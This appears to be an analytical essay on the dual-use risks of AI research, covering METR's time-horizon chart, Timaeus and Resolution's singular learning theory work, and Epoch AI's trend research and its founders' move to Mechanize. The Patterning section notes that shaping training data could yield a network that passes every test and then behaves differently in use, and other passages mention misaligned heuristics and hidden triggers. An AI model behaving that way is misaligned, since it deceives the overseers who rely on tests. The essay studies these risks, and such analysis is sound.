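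They illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented much of that race. But the launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up by showing that it was slightly behind in space.

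The model supports Christiano's argument as long as AI companies are unsure how to turn effort into progress. That uncertainty may be shrinking. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with clear knowledge of how research leads to success, and scaling laws give developers some of that knowledge by predicting how much extra compute will improve performance. Leading AI companies are also often close in capability, and in a decisive race public information is most dangerous when competitors are close.

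In the model, a race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is also always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. This result is awkward for people who test AI, but it has little practical use, because companies will test their own AI systems whether or not anyone publishes the results. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

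Citing earlier work, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a developer might learn from published results that it is falling behind, and sacrifice safety to catch up. One precaution it mentions is reporting only whether a model has passed some high threshold, so that rivals don't get a detailed comparison.

A company can gain a dangerous advantage when rivals know too little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to go slowly, but whose rivals see their progress only after a delay, when they release a product. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build in secret, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. By this reasoning, Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown would be easier to sustain if companies disclosed what their unreleased models could do. One critic expects such disclosure to speed up rivals a lot by showing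 them which research works and helping them raise money.

### Who uses METR's measurements

METR has since published the kind of information Christiano wanted, and one of its charts has become famous. To make it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of programming and research tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

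1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a finance podcast episode with two METR staff members, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Models complete 80% of tasks that are about a quarter as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a β of 1. So Opus 4.6 would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. The same curve would predict 99% success on tasks of around seven minutes, but nobody can confirm that. METR (2026) says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure this.

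AI companies pay close attention to the chart. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", so the reader who had worried about competition over ARC Evals's tests was right. The leading companies also give METR computing credits in return for help with testing.

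Investors use the chart as an argument for buying AI stocks, according to Odd Lots. The Times report mentions a claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market. That is probably a large exaggeration, since investors can also see how quickly AI companies' sales are growing, though the report calls it perhaps only a slight one. But the chart clearly helps people make the case for investing in AI. In Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, a strategist uses it to argue that AI will soon do work that needs whole teams of trained people.

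People can also badly misunderstand a published measurement, as the newsletter does. The horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the AI system fails half the time, but the newsletter presents it as the time the system can work before it starts making mistakes. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR researcher who says that people are "reading too much into the graph". When METR published its result for Claude Mythos in May 2026, many people on social media panicked. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate on software tasks reveals little about reliability or general intelligence.

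The measurements are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical accident. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and says METR timed too few people, from a biased sample. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

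Christiano's argument depends on accurate information about weaknesses as well as strengths, and METR has published both. In a 2025 experiment, it found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed they were about 20% faster. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on abilities that could help automate AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may calm some investors, but they also show developers which weaknesses to work on next.

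There is much less evidence that the chart has influenced policy. METR's researchers told the Times that they want to understand what is happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions, but its report doesn't mention a decision that the chart changed. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the trend instead of the latest figure, which is sensible given how wide the intervals are. Christiano had allowed that an alarming event might move governments before measurements did. Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face, which helped persuade Amodei to call for stronger action in 2026, were events of that kind.

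The chart would need to do enough good to outweigh any risk it added by speeding up AI. That risk can be roughly estimated by assuming the chart sped up AI as much as ChatGPT did, though nobody has shown that its effect was that large. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's effect ranged from one week to 16. If superintelligence is two years away, the forum commenter's guess implies that a speedup of one week adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, and one of 16 weeks at most 0.24.

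METR's measurements could easily be justified if they led a government or a company to take one important precaution it would otherwise have skipped. So far, it is much easier to find investment newsletters that use METR's chart than examples of such a precaution.

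## Timaeus, Resolution and the study of singular learning theory

Timaeus, a nonprofit that started in 2023, used singular learning theory to try to explain how training gives models their abilities, whereas METR tests finished models. Its founders wrote at the outset that this research might speed up AI and said how they would deal with the risk, so readers can compare their promises with what followed. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a much larger nonprofit that plans to have AI systems do a lot of its research.

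### How a simpler solution can win

A neural network's parameters can change without changing its predictions, contrary to what statisticians usually assume about models. In many networks, for example, you can double the weights that feed a neuron and halve the weights that carry its output onward, and the network will compute exactly the same thing. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) to cover such models. Daniel Murfet, whose research plan Timaeus followed, explained the main ideas in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 podcast interview by Daniel Filan.

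Murfet finds the freedom to rescale a neuron uninteresting because it is much the same everywhere. He cares about the freedom that differs between solutions. Two networks can do a task equally well even though one has many more ways to vary its parameters without hurting performance.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. When the margin is small, halving it shrinks the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within that margin of the solution's own by a factor of 2^λ. If a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its extra loss is *a*² + *b*², the qualifying settings form a disc whose area halves when the margin halves, so λ is 1. If the extra loss is just *a*², then *b* can take any value and λ is only ½. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, whose parameters can vary more without raising the loss much.

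The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts by giving some probability to every setting of the parameters and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. A group of settings can gain a lot of probability because each one predicts well, or because there are very many of them. The free energy, *F*, combines the two. It is the negative logarithm of the group's total weight, so the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. After *n* training examples it is approximately

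*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the solution's average loss and the logarithm is natural. Early on, the second term matters a lot and a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. But *n* grows much faster than log *n*, so accuracy wins in the end. The table compares two invented solutions. The simple one has a loss that is 0.01 higher and a coefficient that is 5 lower.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution (*L* = 0.51, λ = 20) | Free energy, complex solution (*L* = 0.50, λ = 25) | Favoured |
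|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 648 | 673 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 2,293 | 2,293 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 5,284 | 5,230 | Complex |

The simple solution is more probable as long as *n* / log *n* is below the gap in coefficients divided by the gap in loss. Here that ratio is 5 / 0.01 = 500, and *n* / log *n* reaches it at about 4,170 examples. The switch is abrupt, with odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 3,640 examples and about 100 to 1 against it at 4,690. Yet the loss falls by only 0.01, which would be hard to spot on a loss curve. Murfet and his colleagues call such a switch a phase transition. Developmental interpretability is the search for these transitions in real networks and for the structures that form during them.

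The figure of 4,170 is a rough estimate, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes Bayesian updating, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Murfet admits that nobody has rigorously justified applying the prediction to gradient descent.

The evidence that singular learning theory applies to neural network training comes from small models. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Transformers learned to fit lines to examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a solution that worked on new problems, then moved to one that memorised the training problems and had a higher learning coefficient. Murfet's group also found four or five stages in the training of a language model with 3 million parameters, most of them barely visible in the loss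 curve.

When Timaeus launched, a reader objected that an S-shaped loss curve doesn't prove a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The group conceded that nobody had established such transitions outside toy networks, though it was fairly confident they exist. In 2024 Murfet still didn't know whether they matter in very large models.

### What safety researchers and developers could each do with it

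Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case where the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is what the developers wanted. Training could then produce the wrong behaviour even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly. Their example is a model trained on thousands of pages of rules. A rough heuristic that complies with most of the rules most of the time takes fewer effective parameters than a solution that captures all the exceptions and moral distinctions, so the model may use the heuristic for some or all of the training run. An ordinary test might not catch this, because both solutions score well on familiar cases.

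Murfet's own motivation comes from a related argument by Nate Soares that capabilities will hold up better than alignment when a model meets new conditions. Some patterns, like arithmetic, explain a huge range of data, and Murfet suspects that training embeds them deep in a model. The values that developers add late in training, through methods like RLHF, may sit closer to the surface and break first. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to use SLT to tell which structures are deep and which are shallow. When he gave the interview, he had ideas for how to do this but little evidence that they would work.

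The same knowledge would also be useful to companies. If researchers can tell which data produces which structure, a developer can buy more of the useful data and drop the rest. Murfet's main worry is that a good theory of how data shapes networks might let people work backwards and design better kinds of network.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI with the steam engine. Engineers built the first engines by trial and error, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and they came to need thermodynamics to make engines safe. This is a good argument for theory, but the history also shows dual use. Engineers used thermodynamics to get more work out of the same fuel, and Rudolf Diesel designed his engine around it.

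### The promises of 2023

The founders first asked for money in 2023 on Manifund, a website where donors fund research proposals. They wanted six months of funding to find out whether phase transitions organise training. They planned to study toy models, then the induction heads that Anthropic had found, then other networks with known internal structure. The last goal they listed was a confidential assessment of the risk that the research would advance capabilities.

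When asked how the project could do harm, the researchers said it could accidentally accelerate capabilities, as other interpretability research could. They added, "We’re not about to share the particular ways we think this could occur". They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident after that, so they budgeted for a fellowship to assess it. Donors gave the project about $145,000.

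Withholding the details makes sense if describing the danger would show others how to create it, which was Conjecture's reason for hiding its interest in certain techniques. But it also means donors can't check the claim that the risk is low, and that claim came from the people asking for the money. A completed assessment by someone else, even a secret one, would have partly fixed this.

Timaeus repeated the warning when it launched later that year. It was asking other researchers for advice, and it promised to have "institutional forms to help us navigate this risk" by the end of the research sprint. It also saw a risk that scientists drawn into alignment by its outreach would end up advancing capabilities. It thought those scientists would take an interest in AI anyway, but that it could influence when they started and what they worked on.

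One reader suggested that Timaeus shouldn't publish by default. Timaeus replied that it already decided project by project whether to publish, and that it believed its current projects posed no significant risk of advancing AI capabilities as a side effect.

Hoogland (2026), who was Timaeus's executive director, has posted the reports on both of its Manifund grants. In his final report on the first, he called the project a major success and went through the research goals one at a time, but he did not mention the risk assessment or the fellowship. He also did not mention them when he closed the second grant in August 2026.

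Timaeus may have carried out the assessment without saying so, since it was meant to be confidential. But it could have announced that the assessment was finished without revealing the contents, and donors had paid for it. The public reports contain no evidence that Timaeus kept its promise, though the omission doesn't prove that it broke it.

The evidence about the institutions is better. Filan interviewed Murfet roughly when the sprint was due to end. Murfet said he had discussed the dual-use question many times with his colleagues, with Lucius Bushnaq and with junior researchers at MIRI. Timaeus prioritised topics where it expected a good trade-off between alignment and capabilities, but he added, "I don't actually have a very systematic way of dealing with this question". So in May 2024 the safeguard seems to have been the judgement of a few thoughtful people who often talked to each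 other, much as it is in most research groups.

### Murfet's conditional argument

Filan put the standard objection to him, which is that a better theory of deep learning will probably be useful in general, so it might help cause a catastrophe about as much as prevent one. Filan asked why people who worry about AI shouldn't leave it alone.

Murfet's answer depends on whether progress in capabilities will stall. Perhaps today's methods can't produce some kind of human reasoning, and human-level AI will require a real insight into networks, training or data. SLT might then supply that insight, and the people trying to prevent the danger would have removed the last obstacle to it. If companies can reach dangerous AI without such an insight, they'll get there anyway, and SLT will make little difference.

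Filan pointed out that alignment could be stuck too, which gives four cases:

| | Building stronger AI needs new theory | Building stronger AI doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Theory is very valuable |
| **Alignment doesn't need it** | Theory is dangerous | Compare how much theory speeds up each |

Murfet placed the world in the top right. He said capabilities had needed essentially no theory so far, while alignment hadn't gained much from experiments. He thought deep learning worked mainly because it was easy, at least compared with the advances he knew from mathematics and physics. That success, he thought, may now lead the people who made it work to underestimate alignment. He also thought it would be embarrassing to face a catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it with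 a few years of hard thought. He said he would change his mind if experiments in the big labs solved the core problems of alignment while capabilities stalled. Theory would then look unnecessary for alignment, and dangerous because it could advance capabilities.

Capabilities have kept growing since then, as METR's time horizons show. Reinforcement learning and much more compute seem to explain much of the growth, and SLT played no known part in it. On the other axis, Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That also fits Murfet's view, although a lack of success with experiments doesn't show that theory would do better. On the whole, events in the two years after the interview support where Murfet placed the world on the two axes.

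Theory can also speed up a field that is already moving, which the argument overlooks by treating "stuck" as a yes-or-no matter. Suppose SLT gave developers a way to choose data that cut the compute needed for a given result by 20%. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every 5.7 months, developers would reach each level of capability about 1.8 months early. By the forum commenter's guess, this would raise the risk by up to 0.11 percentage points if superintelligence were two years away. That harm is small but not negligible, and good safety results could outweigh it.

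A slowdown could also make SLT research more dangerous. If companies or governments limited the compute in training runs, as some versions of Dario Amodei's proposal might require, developers would have to rely on better ideas for gains. An SLT insight that made no difference while everyone was buying more chips could then matter a good deal.

Weighing dual use also depends on whether someone else would have found the insight. Murfet told Filan that he used to do mathematics because each result he proved might otherwise have waited decades. He also said that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's circle had studied how Bayesian learning works in singular models. In a field that small, "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for producing a risky result. The field's size also makes the safety results more valuable, since nobody else was about to produce them.

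Timaeus also sought funding for applied work. It asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four further projects, received $80,680, and looked elsewhere for the rest. Hoogland reported that the group never published one of them, a way of telling whether a model has memorised a test, partly because other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas. It never built a second, a detector for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Someone else succeeded with a similar project, using a statistical method that Hoogland had helped to develop and publish. Timaeus's own involvement in these projects therefore mattered less, for both harm and benefit, than the proposal suggested. The second case also shows open publication working as its supporters hope.

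Murfet said openly that none of this deserves much confidence, and that his answer "could look extremely foolish just six months from now". An experiment, he said, returns roughly what you put into it, whereas a piece of theory can suddenly explain a great many things at once, so the uncertainty again comes from the possibility of a rare breakthrough.

### From reading a network to choosing its data

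In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reverse the task of interpretability, which is to work out what is inside a trained network. Patterning starts with the structure that someone wants and works out which training data will produce it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had called these two tasks "learning to read" and "learning to write" a year earlier.

Let *h* describe the mix of training data, and let μ be a set of measurements of the network's internal structure. For small changes,

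dμ = χ d*h*

where χ is a table of numbers, called susceptibilities, that records how strongly each measurement responds to each kind of data. If there were only one measurement and one kind of data, and χ were 0.2, then raising the measurement by 0.6 would take 3 more units of that data. With many of each, Wang and Murfet invert the whole table:

d*h* = χ† dμ

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like division for matrices and gives the smallest change in the data that will produce the desired change in structure.

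They first tried this on induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern. In a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, they measured which words in the training text engaged the induction heads most. They then trained new models with those words given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, with four models for each setting. Induction heads hardly formed at zero weight, but formed sooner and worked more strongly at two and four times the normal weight. Models with the normal weighting usually had one such head, and those with the fourfold weighting often had three.

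Wang and Murfet measured the loss on ordinary text and found that the model with the normal weighting did best. Forcing one ability, which a developer might do in the hope of speeding up learning, made the model slightly worse overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to report roughly this kind of comparison.

The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small networks learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as in "(())()". The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get a perfect score in training by learning the real rule or by checking only that the counts match. Only testing it on the missing strings would show which it had learned, much as a new situation might reveal whether a model shares its developers' goals.

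Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the learning coefficient of one rule more than the other, then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| Extra strings that are correctly nested except for two closing brackets at the end | 0.4% |
| Extra strings whose counts are off by two | 49.7% |

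The first kind of extra string made all 100 networks learn to count, even though Wang and Murfet replaced only about 18% of the training data and both rules give the same answer on every string they added. The second kind pushed more networks towards the real rule, nesting. Wang and Murfet had chosen those strings to make counting more complex, but the strings simplified both rules, and simplified nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equation, which holds for tiny changes, may not hold for changes as large as theirs.

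The method worked much better for producing the wrong rule than the right one. This matters for dual use because the equation can be applied to a bad target as well as a good one. Wang and Murfet hope to use it to stop a network from developing structures for deception or power-seeking. Someone else could use it to try to produce a network that passes every test and then behaves differently in use. An inspector might notice nothing odd in the added data, because it looks harmless and both rules classify it identically.

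The January 2026 version of the paper has an appendix on uses for alignment but no discussion of misuse or of faster progress in capabilities. Wang and Murfet call the benefits prospective and say that the link between their measurements and actual safety needs more study, but they don't apply the same care to the risks. Given what Timaeus wrote in 2023, it would have been natural to include a paragraph on how developers might use the method, or a sentence saying that they had considered this.

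The amount of compute required protects against misuse for now. Training the small language model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes (runs of the model on a piece of text). Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took 7.7 billion, or roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute for a fixed set of measurements grows only in proportion to it. But a developer who wanted to weigh every word of the training text would need more measurements as the text grew, so the ratio would stay near 500. Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict the measurements, which could remove that obstacle.

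Companies will probably want the method if it becomes cheap. According to Hoogland, Timaeus later applied it to biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during RLHF. One such bias is a preference for long answers. Fixing it would make training follow people's intentions more closely and would also improve the product.

### Resolution and its dual-use review

Resolution brings together Timaeus and researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a few months after it started it had nearly 30 staff and $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Its founders include Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to join Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

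Its founders think that AI companies rely too much on experiments, which can show that a model behaves well in tests but not why it should keep doing so elsewhere. They want to pursue many theoretical ideas at once, hoping that at least one gives people good reason for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. They also admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their largest models. That is reassuring if the worry is that such work advances capabilities, but it also means the work can't have made those models much safer.

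Resolution plans to publish "openly and at a fast pace, subject to dual-use review". This is firmer than what Murfet described in 2024, because it commits the organisation to a review. It also makes publication the default, a change from 2023, when Timaeus said that it did not publish by default.

The founding announcement gives no details of the review, such as who the reviewers are, what criteria they use, whether they can stop a paper or only advise, and whether they look at a project before it begins. Conjecture's public 2022 policy covered most of these points. Resolution could describe its procedure without revealing any results, which would let outsiders judge whether the review is serious.

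The review matters more because Resolution wants AI systems to prove theorems and run experiments under human direction. It thinks theory will help people tell real progress from false progress. If this approach succeeds, results will arrive faster than a small group can examine them. Resolution also hopes to share its tools with other alignment groups. Those tools might be more useful to AI companies than any single paper, and a review that looks only at papers would miss them.

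Before he joined Resolution, Jeremy Gillen feared that an organisation devoted to automating alignment research might contribute to research that makes AI more capable and shortens the time left. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he announced that he and four colleagues would continue MIRI's theoretical work on how minds and agents function. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of the abilities that AI systems already have, and will avoid automation research that might improve them in general. He still didn't want his team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does, and he considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence a higher priority than most technical safety work.

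One part of Resolution's plan is in tension with his guess. The founders say that current models lack research taste, the judgement of which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They propose to gather experts, have them exercise that judgement often, and collect data "so that models climb up to higher levels of taste". A model that learned to pick promising experiments in alignment would very likely be better at picking them in AI research generally. If poor taste is what keeps AI systems from doing most of that research, then Resolution intends to help remove the kind of obstacle that Murfet warned about in 2024.

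In Resolution's defence, the AI companies are working on the same problem with far more money. Anthropic's spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 60 times Resolution's grant. A company would probably discover within months anything Resolution learned about research taste. Even so, those months may matter a lot by then. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, and by the forum commenter's guess, a month lost from the last two years adds up to 0.06 percentage points of risk.

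Gillen says Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions of this issue. Until it does, outsiders have to rely on their opinions of the people in charge, and those opinions differ. Resolution withdrew a job offer to one researcher, who replied publicly that the decision was a bad sign about whether Resolution has the virtues an organisation needs for dual-use research.

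## Epoch AI's trend research and the founding of Mechanize

Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, counts chips, estimates how much compute companies use and tracks how fast models improve. It publishes nearly all of this work. It doesn't build AI systems or try to make them safe. Funders who feared an AI catastrophe paid for much of the research because they wanted to know how much time was left. In April 2025, two of Epoch's researchers and a former colleague launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible.

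### What Epoch measures

Several of the estimates above use a 5.7-month doubling time for training compute, which comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and four colleagues collected figures for 123 notable AI systems and set up Epoch around the same time, with Sevilla as director and Besiroglu as associate director.

Epoch then estimated how much developers gain from better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) compares more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so the reduction over two years could be between 3-fold and 28-fold. Governments need this estimate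 to know how quickly a compute threshold like the European Union's will weaken, and companies could use it to decide whether to spend more on chips or on researchers.

Since late 2025, Epoch has also published the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if nobody has given them the same tests. It assumes that a model with ability *C* will get this share of a benchmark's questions right:

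1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% for GPT-5.

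Stanford University's annual AI Index and the website Our World in Data both use Epoch's figures. Sevilla has pointed out that two well-known warnings about fast progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's research, although he disagrees with both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the second, went on to run an AI investment fund, so people who fear rapid progress and people who bet on it have both used the same figures. But Epoch's figures mostly describe what developers have already done, and researchers at a leading company know more about that than Epoch does. Christiano made the same point when he argued for publishing what models can do.

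### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

One of Epoch's papers deals directly with how to train a model. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) checks the rule from DeepMind that model size and training text should grow equally. Jordan Hoffmann's group had estimated the rule in three ways, and the third gave a different answer from the other two. It used a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

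*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

As in the earlier formulas, the constant *E* is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text.

Epoch's researchers didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart in which each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered about 240 training runs and fitted the formula again. They also noticed that DeepMind's margins of error were too narrow. Margins that small would have required over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Since a margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, DeepMind's were at least 35 times too narrow. DeepMind's researchers then traced the error to their fitting program, which had stopped before reaching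 the best fit.

The table shows the results of applying both versions to the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text.

| | DeepMind's third estimate | Epoch's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the loss | 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.339 + 411 / *D*^0.285 | 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366 |
| Best model size | 41 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
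| Best amount of text | 2.4 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Fall in loss from 1,000 times the compute | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The last row matters to forecasters because the corrected formula predicts about a quarter less improvement from a thousandfold increase in compute than DeepMind's version does. Under the corrected formula, models are already closer to the lowest loss they can reach.

A developer would look at the middle rows. If Epoch's version is right, a company that followed DeepMind's third estimate could switch to the corrected split and reach the same loss with 11% less compute at Chinchilla's scale, or 28% less at 1,000 times that scale. Compute doubles every 5.7 months, so these savings equal about one month and 2.7 months of compute growth, respectively.

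The real speed-up was probably close to zero, because few developers had been making the mistake. The popular rule of about 20 tokens per parameter came from DeepMind's other two estimates, which Epoch's correction confirmed. Companies were also moving away from the rule. In April 2024, the month Epoch's paper came out, Meta released a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the rule's ratio. A company with millions of users may care more about a small model's lower running costs than about saving compute in training.

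So the paper's harm and benefit were both small. Three of its four authors (Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett) founded Mechanize a year later. The fourth, Josh You, continued to estimate what AI companies spend on compute.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch had lost some of its supporters' trust before Mechanize existed. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%, and Epoch added a note to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

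A contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong in January that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Several contributors said they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Besiroglu replied for Epoch and admitted the mistake. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping some back to check the results.

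Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could use a private test with answers to choose between training methods. Suppose one method produces a model that solves 10% of the problems and another produces one that solves 16%. With 50 problems, that gap could easily be luck, but with 300 it would be a little over twice the standard error, which is enough to guide the choice. A mathematician who wanted to help the public track AI might reasonably have refused to help one company in this way.

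Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing time and a different set of problems, so the gap between the two scores isn't evidence of cheating. But it shows why people wanted an independent tester, and why they minded that Epoch's largest client for this benchmark was OpenAI.

### Three researchers start a company

Besiroglu announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. The company would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. The backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh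 Patel, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". Another X user thought the launch almost confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most advanced models. Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders well, which some critics took as an endorsement.

Over the next few days Sevilla answered critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who fund and work on AI safety. He said he was staying at Epoch, and that its staff held a range of views, which he thought helped them work out what would happen. He had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of them as he learned more. He had also written that day that "on net I support faster development of AI", because people would benefit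 sooner. He worried less about a violent takeover by AI than about a few people gaining too much power, or humanity gradually losing its influence.

### What the safety money paid for

The accusation of betrayal depends partly on what donors had been promised. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch about $2 million in 2022 and about $6.9 million over two years in 2023. Both grants were for general support of Epoch's research into machine learning trends, which would help people forecast advanced AI. They came from Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI, so the critics are right that this was safety money. But a general-support grant pays for an organisation's work as a whole, and Epoch did produce the forecasts and data that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

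Barnett said that, as far as he knew, the grant that had supported him had no condition about slowing AI down. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and denied that any philanthropic money had gone into it.

In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. One forum reader argued that if its leaders changed their minds about the risk during that time, they may have spent some of the money after they no longer held the views donors thought they were supporting. He suggested that an organisation in that position might owe donors a refund of the unspent money, though he wasn't sure this applied to Epoch. The question is fair, given Sevilla's account of growing more sceptical, but donors who pay for a forecast should expect that the findings may change the forecasters' minds.

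Barnett wrote that Mechanize's founders didn't plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from their earlier jobs. A critic objected that "meaningfully" still allowed considerable use, and Barnett replied that nobody had offered any evidence against him. There is still no public evidence that Mechanize used any particular Epoch result. Its products also have little to do with Epoch's best-known research, since a formula for dividing compute between parameters and text doesn't help anyone build a simulated office.

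The founders did take with them their skills, their reputations and a detailed picture of where AI was heading. One critic argued that their knowledge of trends must have influenced their decision to start the company, and it very likely did. This is the last of the four routes from a finding to faster AI described at the start, in which people who learned to measure AI go on to build it. No publication rule would have prevented it, because most of what the founders had learned at Epoch was already public.

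### Why the founders wanted faster AI

Mechanize's founders never claimed to share their critics' fears. Someone who had listened to three of their podcast interviews was confident that they didn't accept the main arguments for AI risk and didn't consider themselves part of the safety community. If so, they acted on beliefs they had stated openly, which makes the charge of hypocrisy weak but doesn't make their decision a good one.

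Mechanize estimated that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and argued that automating their work would bring explosive growth and goods nobody can yet imagine. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in jobs AI can't do. If wages fell instead, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and welfare. He didn't explain how people who own no assets would share in the gains without generous welfare, and automating all valuable work, as Mechanize aims to do, would leave few jobs for people to move into.

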